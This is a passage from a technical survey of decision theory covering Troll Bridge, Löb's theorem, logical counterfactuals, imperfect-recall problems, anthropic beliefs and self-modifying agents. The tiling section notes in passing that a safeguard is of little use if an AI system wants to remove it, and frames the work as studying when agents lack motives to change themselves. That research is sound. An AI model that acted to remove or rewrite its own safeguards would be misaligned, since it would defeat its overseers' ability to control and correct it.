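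Normally crosses: 0.98 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.85

Normally stays: 0.98 × 5 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95

Experience can reinforce either habit. An agent that normally crosses gets 10 in 98 crossings out of 99, so it values crossing at about 9.90 and keeps crossing. An agent that normally stays crosses only when it explores, always gets 0 when it does, and keeps staying. Demski argues that the agent's eventual habit doesn't depend on its initial estimates, because an agent that takes account of proofs will end up staying even if it starts by crossing. He credits the main ideas to Sam Eisenstat, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

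The argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to any system of axioms that can describe its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. According to the theorem, such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove. So to show that S has a proof, it is enough to prove within the system that a proof of S would make S true.

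Let S be "if the agent crosses on problem n, it gets 0". Demski's sketch then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the theorem prover has proved S by day f(n), when the early stage chooses.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either this is an exploration round or the agent's best policy is to cross.
3. Given the proof of S, the early prices value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, provided n is large enough for prices to reflect such proofs. The best policy is therefore to stay.
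4. So this must be an exploration round. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. A proof of S would therefore make S true. The theorem prover can establish this too, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

Once the early stage has this proof, the agent crosses only when it explores. S is then true in every round, because the agent either stays or crosses and gets 0. No experiment can show the agent that anything is wrong, although it could have gotten 10 by crossing when it wasn't exploring.

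Making the cut-off grow more slowly only postpones this. In the bet on a digit of pi, a slower-growing f helps because each problem has its own digit, which can be too hard to compute in that problem's early stage. But the argument about the bridge is the same for every problem, so if the early stage keeps getting longer, it will eventually be long enough for the proof to be found. A cut-off that stopped growing would avoid the proof if it stopped soon enough, but the early prices would also stop improving.

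### Doubts about the proof

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano said in a comment that he didn't believe it. Christiano suggested considering a trader that begins with 90% of the market's wealth and trades to make the agent cross. This trader might keep the price of crossing high for some time after the theorem prover proved S. The agent would then cross without exploring and get 10, so step 3 would fail, and a proof of S would no longer guarantee that S was true.

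Demski replied that in one version of logical induction, prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement has a proof, which would bankrupt the trader immediately. He would be surprised if the outcome were much different in versions where prices move quickly but not instantly. But he could see how the delay might block the argument, and agreed that someone should check.

His later post *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives a fuller account, but mostly for idealised agents. One of these assigns probability 0 to anything its axioms refute and follows a "chicken rule", which makes it cross if it is ever certain that it won't. The payoffs are now 10 for crossing, 0 for staying and −10 for an explosion, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Much the same argument shows that the agent stays. It would stay even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point,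 because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. He omits the derivation, so he doesn't answer Christiano's question about how quickly prices respond. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to a search with limited time, because such a search can prove only finitely many statements. Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches, but admitted that it needs further assumptions because a limited search may not find the right proof.

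Another commenter noticed that the post's proof for a purely logical agent applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The 2017 sketch avoids this flaw by dropping both of its suppositions before using the theorem.

If Christiano is right, the agent avoids the problem because the market responds slowly to proofs. Demski finds this kind of escape unprincipled, since making the market better at logic would make the agent's decisions worse. He objects similarly to a commenter's proposal that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous proof. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, while its beliefs were still unreliable.

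Some commenters thought the agent's reasoning was sound. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is good, which would mean proving its own axioms consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so crossing really would be a bad sign. Demski accepts that an agent that needs proof before it acts may reasonably stay. He doesn't accept this defense for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk.

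He objects that the reasoning is circular and illustrates this with chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she shouldn't make the move. Demski conceded that a player may sensibly infer something about her skill from a move that looks bad for independent reasons. But she can't count the move as bad only because making it would show that she plays badly.

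Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, the agent avoids an act because the act would be evidence of something wrong with itself. Unlike the smoking gene, though, the troll's trigger is part of a problem the agent fully understands, and Demski says his usual defences of EDT don't work here.

### Suppositions that survive a proof

A causal early stage would cross if its graph treated the exploration draw as independent of its choice of policy. Supposing that it adopts the policy of crossing, it still expects to be in an exploration round 2% of the time:

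Cross: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.80

Stay: 5

A functional early stage gets the same figures if it treats the draw as a separate computation from S(m), the choice of policy. Under either rule, step 3 of Demski's argument fails. An agent with a proof of S would still value crossing at 9.80, so it would cross in an ordinary round and get 10, contradicting S. Löb's theorem then gives no reason to think S is provable. The conditional estimate also stays high, so in practice the causal, functional and evidential values would all favour crossing.

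To reason this way, the agent must ignore a proof of S inside the supposition but keep most of its other mathematics, and there is no agreed rule for which theorems to keep.

#### Short proofs

An early conjecture by Garrabrant uses proof length to define logical counterfactuals. If "A implies B" has a short proof, and any proof of "A implies not B" is much longer, then B counts as what would happen if A were true. Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a counterexample that contains the Troll Bridge problem without the troll. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

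Suppose the agent takes action 1. It must have found that proof, and Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent takes action 1. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, so the agent gets 0. This is a short proof that action 1 gives 0, although anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic would say that it would have given 10. Eisenstat's counterexample also works if the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length.

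*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a measure of distance based on proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later based a variant of logical induction on proof lengths. It gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace probabilities with a more general kind of number, and its answers may not be the ones an agent should act on.

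#### A logical graph and a search for proofs

The graph-based attempt in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the agent's algorithm its own node, as FDT does. Soares and Fallenstein point out that whoever constructs the graph has to recognise the algorithm even when another player's version is in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. The graph also needs a rule for how a change to that node spreads. If the other player copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the change should clearly affect that player. The effect on a program that never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it is much less clear.

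Their proof-based attempt does not use the graph. The algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the outcomes for the agent are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The algorithm finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. The proof automatically accounts for the twin, so nobody has to specify where the copies are.

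This method needs an impossible computer that can tell whether a proof exists, and it can't choose sensibly when outcomes depend on chance. It can also give wrong advice about other programs. Suppose a program always chooses Low and gets 1, when it could have chosen Medium to get 2 or High to get 3. Because the program provably never chooses Medium, one can prove that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. If the method checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

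The algorithm avoids this mistake when it analyses itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to take either that action, which is a contradiction, or another action that provably leads to the same outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. But protection against spurious proofs isn't enough in the troll bridge problem, where a proof-based agent of this general kind proves that crossing would be a disaster and so doesn't cross.

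#### Matching conditional probabilities without obeying them

By 2021 Demski had come to think that counterfactual values should usually equal conditional ones. He argues that if the two differ, someone can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. To get the agent across the bridge, he proposes letting the two values differ only inside a supposition. If the agent supposes that it has proved S, the conditional value of crossing falls to 0, but the counterfactual value can stay at 10. The agent would still cross, so the proof never appears and the two values agree in every situation the agent actually meets.

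The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski thinks this would just punish everyone who doesn't use EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross either, nobody could get the 10.

Demski has no rules that would make the two values agree. Loose rules might let an error about an untried option last forever. In one of his examples, a perfect predictor puts $10 in a large box if she expects the agent to leave a small box containing $1. An agent that thinks causally takes only the large box, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that taking both would have paid $11. A trader who bet that taking both would have paid $1 probably loses the stake, because the market settles the bet by this conclusion instead of cancelling it. Demski has not verified that this would happen, but he suspects that such an agent might never learn to take one box.

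Demski also considers keeping cancellable bets but pricing them as basic contracts rather than as ratios of ordinary probabilities. The price of "10 if I cross" might then stay high even after a proof that crossing yields 0. This approach would keep the agent close to EDT, but it departs from the standard definition of conditional probability, and he had not worked out a version that succeeds.

### Testing every promise

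*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids defining what reward an untaken option would have given. Its agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it estimates its reward in advance and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option and promises a specific reward.

The agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must take the actions it recommends infinitely often. The agent may keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the total amount by which the rewards fall short of its predictions grows without limit.

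In the five-and-ten problem, let $5 be a reward of 0.5 and $10 a reward of 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is correct every time the agent follows it. The agent can therefore estimate its reward at less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it can't overestimate on average, its average reward must approach 1, so the fraction of rounds in which it takes the $5 approaches 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose sum over time is infinite, so even one that has lost all its wealth can eventually afford another try. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much the agent loses to bad hypotheses.

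These tests are ordinary choices and need not be random, so a predictor can foresee them. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, when the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends taking one box, it finds the box full. The agent learns to take one box, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that such agents generally choose as EDT recommends. At the bridge, a hypothesis that promises 10 for crossing would outbid one that promises 5 for staying, whatever anyone had proved. If the troll punished only a separate random exploration step, the agent would learn to cross. But if the troll punished the first crossing chosen by auction, and every later one made without a record of safe crossings, the agent would rightly learn to stay.

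This way of learning agrees with EDT without calculating conditional expectations, but a defender of CDT need not accept the standard behind it. The standard's conditions depend only on the rewards the agent receives. Research on learning often uses a different standard, which is to minimise regret, the amount by which another option would have earned more. In the paper's variant of Newcomb's problem, always taking one option earns 0.75 when the other would have earned 1, and always taking the other earns 0.25 with no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the 0.75. Someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes could prefer the option with no regret.

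The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the agent must keep testing attractive promises even when one failure would be catastrophic. The conditions apply to whatever options the agent is given. For example, in a long series of bets on digits of pi, the agent learns to pay if it chooses a policy before each digit is known, but to refuse if it chooses only after hearing that the digit is even.

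## A driver who cannot tell two exits apart: when the choice rules agree

In most of the cases so far, changing the choice rule changed what the agent did. Several results suggest that the rules agree more closely if the agent has the right beliefs about which of several identical decisions it is facing. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver.

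A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (a payoff of 0) and the second leads home (4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he needs a single policy for both. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he earns on average:

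4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when he continues at each exit with probability p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. When he chooses his policy in the bar, the evidential, causal and functional rules all recommend p = 2/3, because the policy causes what he does at both exits.

It is less clear what he should do on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has planned to continue. At an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. He now wants to abandon his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

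### Two ways to guess where one is

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each place by how often the agent expects to be there. A driver with p = 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. He therefore assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first exit.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version used here, keeps the original probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the exits the driver reaches on that trip. One third of trips stop at the first exit and two thirds reach both, so the first exit gets a probability of 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein described both rules and had no firm view about which was right.

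Philosophers know the dispute from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory after each awakening. When she wakes, self-indication gives heads a probability of 1/3 and self-sampling gives it 1/2.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, tests de se beliefs by the decisions they lead to. In one game, Beauty presses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays only if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 per awakening if it landed tails. Before the toss, always pressing Right is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Always pressing Left is worth 1.5 if Left pays 3, which is worse than Right, and 2.5 if Left pays 5, which is better.

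A causal agent counts only the payoff from the present awakening. An evidential agent counts both tails awakenings, because its choice now is evidence of its choice at the other one. The table gives the values that each combination assigns to Left and Right when Beauty wakes:

| Choice rule and beliefs | Left pays 3 (Right is best) | Left pays 5 (Left is best) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 1 against 1.33: Right | 1.67 against 1.33: Left |
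| EDT with SSA | 1.5 against 2: Right | 2.5 against 2: Left |
| CDT with SSA | 1.5 against 1: Left | 2.5 against 1: Left |
| EDT with SIA | 1 against 2.67: Right | 1.67 against 2.67: Right |

The top two combinations get both games right because they count the extra tails awakening exactly once. CDT with SIA counts it in the probability, and EDT with SSA counts it in the payoff. CDT with SSA never counts it, and EDT with SIA counts it twice.

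### Taylor's theorem and its evidential counterpart

In what Jessica Taylor calls a memoryless environment, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and acts on it without remembering anything earlier, until the run ends with a payoff. Taylor proved that CDT with self-indication can follow any optimal UDT policy in such an environment. This is because, when the policy is optimal, a causal agent never expects to gain by acting differently at one decision while following the policy everywhere else. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved much the same thing for their own class of problems.

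The driver shows why this works. At p = 2/3, with a probability of 3/5 for the first exit, his options are worth:

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The driver has no reason to change. For any p, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach, and the numerator is the slope of his average payoff, 4p − 3p². So he sees a gain from continuing only where a slightly higher p would raise that average. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove this link between one-off gains and small policy changes for all games of this type.

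If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, her simulation is simply another place where the agent makes the same decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* applies this to a Newcomb predictor who is right only 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. On average the agent decides 1.5 times per game, and 0.5 of those decisions are simulated, so self-indication gives a one-third chance of being the simulation. For a causal agent, taking one box is then better by:

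1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Multiplying this by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is also the difference between the two policies before the game begins ($750,000 for one box and $251,000 for both).

Caspar Oesterheld found the corresponding result for EDT with self-sampling. An evidential driver assumes that he makes the same choice at both exits. Self-sampling splits the probability of a long trip between its two exits, and the evidential calculation adds the halves back together. The result is 4p − 3p², the same formula as in the bar, so he chooses p = 2/3.

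Taylor's theorem holds only if the agent can randomise. In another of Conitzer's games, Beauty wakes three times and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it every time. If she can't randomise, her best policy is always to press Left, but a causal agent following that policy would gain $100 by pressing Right once. The only stable policy is always to press Right, which earns $100. If she can randomise, her best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time. This is worth about $221, and a causal agent can follow it.

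### Stable policies that aren't the best

Despite the theorem, a causal agent may not find the best policy, because other policies may be stable too. Wei Dai showed this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never exiting. Continuing with probability p then gives an expected payoff of 1 − p + 2p², so the driver should always continue, which yields 2.

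Suppose, however, that his policy is always to exit. He must then be at the first exit, since he would never reach the second. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so CDT with self-indication recommends exiting. In the original problem, the same reasoning counts against always exiting. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that continuing once would take that driver home. Under Dai's payoffs, continuing a quarter of the time is also stable, although it is worth 0.875, the lowest value of any policy.

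EDT with self-sampling avoids this, because the driver compares policies for both exits at once and chooses to continue. But it coordinates only decisions that follow the same observation. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent first chooses Left, Centre or Right, and later X or Y. If it chooses Left, it returns to the first choice with no memory of having made it. The agent gets 5 for choosing Left, then Right, then X. It gets 1 for choosing Right immediately and then Y, and 0 for anything else.

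The policy "Right, then Y" earns 1, and the agent can't improve it by changing only one choice. Changing both, to an even mixture of Left and Right followed by X, earns 5/4. CDT with self-indication can stay at "Centre, then X", which earns 0, because no single change to it reaches the payoff of 5.

Dai's example was an objection to Demski's post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, which Demski then corrected by adopting Dai's ordering, from best to worst at coordination:

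UDT 1.0 > EDT with SSA > CDT with SIA

CDT with self-indication may fail to coordinate even copies that see the same thing. EDT with self-sampling can coordinate those copies, but not copies that see different things. Dai thought UDT 1.0 could probably coordinate at least some copies that see different things, though others seem to need UDT 1.1.

The ordering matters for an agent with little computing power. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A causal agent with self-indication can search for a stable policy through small improvements, though this can also take very long in the worst case. A short early stage might therefore have to accept a policy that is stable but possibly not the best.

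*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* extends the causal pairing to near-copies. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's forgetful twin chooses twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the twin cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The agent can model each of the twin's choices as three simulations of itself, whose majority she follows five times in six. With self-indication, a causal agent may cooperate about 88% of the time, which is the best policy. But always defecting is also stable, and so is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy.

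This approach requires the other party's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour changes abruptly, as with a predictor who fills the box once she is 95% confident, a causal agent may have no reasonable beliefs about where it is that would lead it to the best policy.

### Doubting a full box

Demski had treated the choice rule and updatelessness as separate problems, keeping the first simple and blaming every bad result on the second. The pairings made him doubt this division, because an agent that updates can sometimes act like an updateless one if it is unsure where it is.

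He illustrates the need for doubt with a version of the transparent boxes problem in which the small box holds $100 and the large one can hold $1,000. The predictor first runs a perfect simulation in which the agent sees both boxes full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills both boxes for the real agent. Otherwise, she leaves the large box empty.

Suppose the agent sees two full boxes and is certain they are real. It can infer that it will take only one, since otherwise it would not be seeing two full boxes. Taking both then has probability zero, so EDT can't evaluate it. Exploration doesn't help, because the simulation explores in the same way. An agent that explores by refusing any action it is nearly certain to take would be forced to take both, for what Demski calls "a really weird reason".

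An agent that may be in the simulation can evaluate both options. If its policy is to take one box, it sees full boxes once in the simulation and once in reality, so it gives each a probability of one half. In the simulation, taking one box gets the real agent $1,000 instead of $100. In reality, it costs $100. If the agent cares about the real agent's money, taking one box is better on average by:

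0.5 × $900 − 0.5 × $100 = $400

A logical inductor can't easily represent this doubt, because it treats whatever it observes as true, including the results of its own calculations. If a trader works out a digit of pi and bets on it, the price moves to match, and the inductor has no natural way to represent the possibility that someone may have tampered with the trader's arithmetic. But an altered copy in the bet on the digit would need to consider that possibility.

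An agent that conditions on an inductor's prices would not learn this from experience either. It sees full boxes in reality only when it takes one box, so it never tests its price for taking both. If a wealthy trader bets that taking both would turn out very well, the agent adopts that policy. It then sees full boxes only when it explores by taking one, and becomes nearly certain that it takes one box whenever it sees them full.

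Demski points out that the agent could get the missing information by running its own program on the observation "both boxes are full", noting what it does, and comparing this with what then happens in reality. He had not found a way to build this into a working algorithm. The doubt is unnecessary for an early stage that chooses before it sees any boxes.

### Counting the calculator twice

The mistake of combining EDT with self-indication can also occur in an ordinary bet about arithmetic. In an example from Paul Christiano, an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then outputs "true." Someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet loses about $9 on average, so the agent should refuse.

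Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this choice, each with its own calculator, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if it is false, 0.01N do. An EDT agent that has updated to 99% treats everyone who saw "true" as choosing alike, and values the bet at:

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

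It accepts. Judged from the original 50%, the same policy is worth:

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N

The agent uses the calculator's report twice, once to raise its probability and again to count how many copies share its choice. It multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by another 99 to 1 and gets 9,801 to 1, so it bets as if it were 99.99% sure.

A commenter described how an agent could use this mistake to fool itself. The agent pays $10 for a 1% chance of winning $100 for a charity, and plans to make 1,000 copies of itself if it wins. Under self-indication, it then assigns about a 91% chance to having won, so the ticket seems worth $91 to the charity when it is really worth $1.

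Christiano would keep EDT and drop the update. He thinks the only reasonable version of EDT uses the prior probabilities and counts every copy that would make the same choice, so he doesn't treat updatelessness as an optional addition. On this view, Bayesian updating describes part of that calculation rather than a separate step before it.

#### When the evidence is a proof

Oesterheld's pairing also passes the calculator test. Self-sampling rules out only the possibilities in which nobody sees what the agent sees. Somebody sees "true" either way, so the statement's probability stays at 50%. But even this limited updating can go wrong when the agent's choice is evidence about copies that have learned something different.

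Suppose two unrelated mathematical statements each have a 50% chance of being true. One copy tries to prove the first and another tries to prove the second, and each succeeds if its statement is true. A copy that succeeds may bet that both are true, winning $1 if so and losing $1.50 if not. Once it has a proof, it gives the other statement a 50% chance. If both are true, the other copy has a proof too and makes the same bet, so an EDT agent values the pair's bets at:

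0.5 × 2 × $1 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.25

Before either copy starts work, there is a one-quarter chance that both statements are true and a one-half chance that exactly one is:

0.25 × 2 × $1 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25

An early stage that reasoned evidentially and chose before the proofs were available would refuse the bet. Conitzer gives a similar example with a three-sided coin, where an evidential agent with self-sampling beliefs also chooses the worse policy.

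#### Does EDT need to be updateless?

These examples give an EDT agent that cares about all its copies a strong reason to judge policies by earlier beliefs, but they don't show that an updateless agent must use EDT. As a commenter on Christiano's example suggested, an FDT agent that updates and then counts every copy running its function makes the same mistake. A causal agent that counts only the effects of its own bet avoids this mistake, and it has to update to bet sensibly. The problem comes from choosing on behalf of many copies, whichever decision theory links their choices.

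A selfish agent may have less reason to ignore what it has learned. Christiano imagines splitting an agent into copies A and B. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens. Before they know which copy they are, both want to press. Once A learns that it is A, pressing helps only someone else. Christiano thinks the disagreement over the transparent boxes is similarly about values or identity, although he is less sure of this than of his argument about the calculator.

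A logically updateless agent's choice of policy may also depend on how much calculation its early prices already contain. Exact copies running the same early stage prove the same things, so they don't count a proof twice. If the agent also counts near-copies that have proved other things, double counting could already affect its choice of policy. Stopping the calculation earlier would leave fewer such proofs to count.

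## An agent that chooses its own successor

An agent that can edit its own code could pick its own choice rule, but it needs a choice rule to do so, and someone else still has to pick that first one. Researchers use "son of X" for the agent that a follower of theory X would build as its replacement or turn itself into. If CDT, EDT and FDT all had the same son, it wouldn't matter which of them the agent started with.

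### Rewriting before Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at noon, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The predictor may examine the agent's code at 8 a.m., after the rewrite, or she may have examined the old code at 6 a.m. and worked out from it what the agent would do at noon.

A causal agent treats the two cases differently. If the predictor looks at 8 a.m., the rewrite causes her forecast, so a one-boxing successor is worth the usual $990,000 and a two-boxing successor $11,000. If she looked at 6 a.m., the agent holds her forecast fixed, and a two-boxing successor is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined its code after 7 a.m. and both boxes if she relied on the old code. *Son of CDT*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes the time of writing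 as "a special moment of magical significance" to the successor. Decades later, the successor would still take both boxes from someone who had studied the original agent at 6 a.m. on the day of the rewrite. It would also still be open to extortion by the virus writer in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail example, who works from an earlier copy of the code.

An evidential agent also wants its successor to take one box from the 6 a.m. predictor. If it writes a one-boxing successor, she very probably foresaw this and filled box B. But if the agent has already calculated her forecast by 7 a.m., its choice gives it no further evidence, and it writes a successor that takes both boxes from her. So 7 a.m. matters for son of EDT too, because its policy depends on what its parent knew then. A functional agent wants its successor to take one box from the 6 a.m. predictor if her forecast depends on the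 agent's function, and it may want this even after calculating the forecast.

### A parent that ignores its successor's correlations

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an evidential agent wouldn't turn itself into updateless EDT. In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program that can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each program is either an updateless evidential program or one that always keeps its dollar. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless program, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her own choice of program is no evidence about what Bob deploys or what his program does. Nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice.

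Once deployed, Alice's updateless program would compare:

Pay: 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4

Keep the dollar: $0

So it would pay, and Bob's updateless program would pay for the same reason. Alice can foresee all this when she compares the programs:

Deploy the updateless program: 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4

Deploy the program that keeps its dollar: 0.5 × $10 = $5

She deploys the selfish program. If Bob does the same, both get nothing, although two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each.

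The updateless program's decision to pay would be evidence about Bob's program, but Alice's decision to deploy the updateless program is not evidence about it. Finnveden concludes that son of EDT acts on its parent's correlations and ignores its own. It may keep gathering evidence about which agents its parent was correlated with.

The result depends on Alice seeing no link between her choice and Bob's, which is a strong assumption if they reason alike. She would deploy the updateless program if doing so raised her probability that Bob's program would pay by more than 10 percentage points. She would also have a good reason to deploy it if she and Bob could each see what the other had deployed.

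### A rule that keeps itself

Because the starting rule affects the successor, letting the agent choose its rule only raises the question of which rule should guide that choice, and so on. The regress stops only when an agent sees no advantage in switching from the rule it already uses. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem does see an advantage in switching. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since it implies that agents should change how they decide as soon as possible.

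*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* makes the same complaint about FDT. In the game between guard and inmate, clones that follow the published formula get −0.5 on average instead of 3.5, so an FDT agent that expected to play this game would give up any amount of utility below 4 to rewrite itself first.

Even if F(guard) and F(inmate) both depend on some deeper computation C, setting F(guard) leaves C and F(inmate) unchanged, because the do operator cuts the arrows leading into F(guard). To change both outputs, the agent would have to set C instead. The version of FDT that ranks policies does this, because it sets a policy node above all the individual outputs. The FDT paper mentions this version only in a footnote, which disappointed the post's author. Since UDT 1.0 has a similar fault, the example counts against choosing one response at a time, whichever choice rule an agent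 uses.

Self-endorsement is also an imperfect test. If a billionaire offered agents enough money to rewrite themselves to pick the alphabetically first option, almost any sensible rule would recommend the rewrite. And an agent that values every outcome equally would never prefer to change its rule, however bad the rule was. A useful result has to exclude such bribes and explain why the agent trusts its later decisions.

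### What the tiling theorems prove

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch such results for two versions of UDT. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it over time, so that it repeats like a tile on a floor. One stage of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They are partly motivated by AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if an AI system wants to remove it.

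UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy. Some actions are self-modifications, which force particular later responses. Every policy that includes self-modifications has an "effective policy" that produces the same outward behavior without them. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and later behave as the soldering would have made it behave.

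The first theorem assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because following that policy's effective policy directly is just as good. The proof takes two lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once and so never has to trust its later decisions. A realistic agent can't work out all its later decisions in advance, and has to trust them for more general reasons.

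UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. The second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when judged separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

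The third theorem gives the agent more of a reason. Suppose an agent expects a counterfactual mugging with a $100 payment and a $1,000 prize, and can first solder its circuits so that it will pay. The argument has four steps:

1. Soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder, given that the agent will pay anyway. Here that is $450.
2. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do when the predictor asks for money, but it knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0 from the same prior.
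3. It expects that choice to be worth at least as much as the best response it could force on itself now, and to fit with its present act.
4. Leaving its circuits alone is therefore worth at least $450 too, so it has no reason to solder them.

An EDT agent that updates expects to refuse to pay once it has lost the toss. Leaving its circuits alone has an expected value of zero, so it solders them.

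The theorem allows only modifications that fix a single later response and don't force further modifications. Step 3 also makes the strong assumption that the agent knows or overestimates the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

#### Whether the result needs an evidential rule

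All these formulas condition on acts or policies, and a footnote says that UDT avoids causal notions, in line with "a more evidentialist conception of decision theory". But the proof of the first theorem requires only that some policy without self-modification be just as good. The same proof works if the agent ranks policies by intervening on them, provided the fairness assumption holds for the resulting values. An updateless causal agent could then endorse taking both boxes from the 6 a.m. predictor, while an updateless evidential agent endorsed taking one. Both agents would pass the test, so we can't use it to decide between causal and evidential decision theory.

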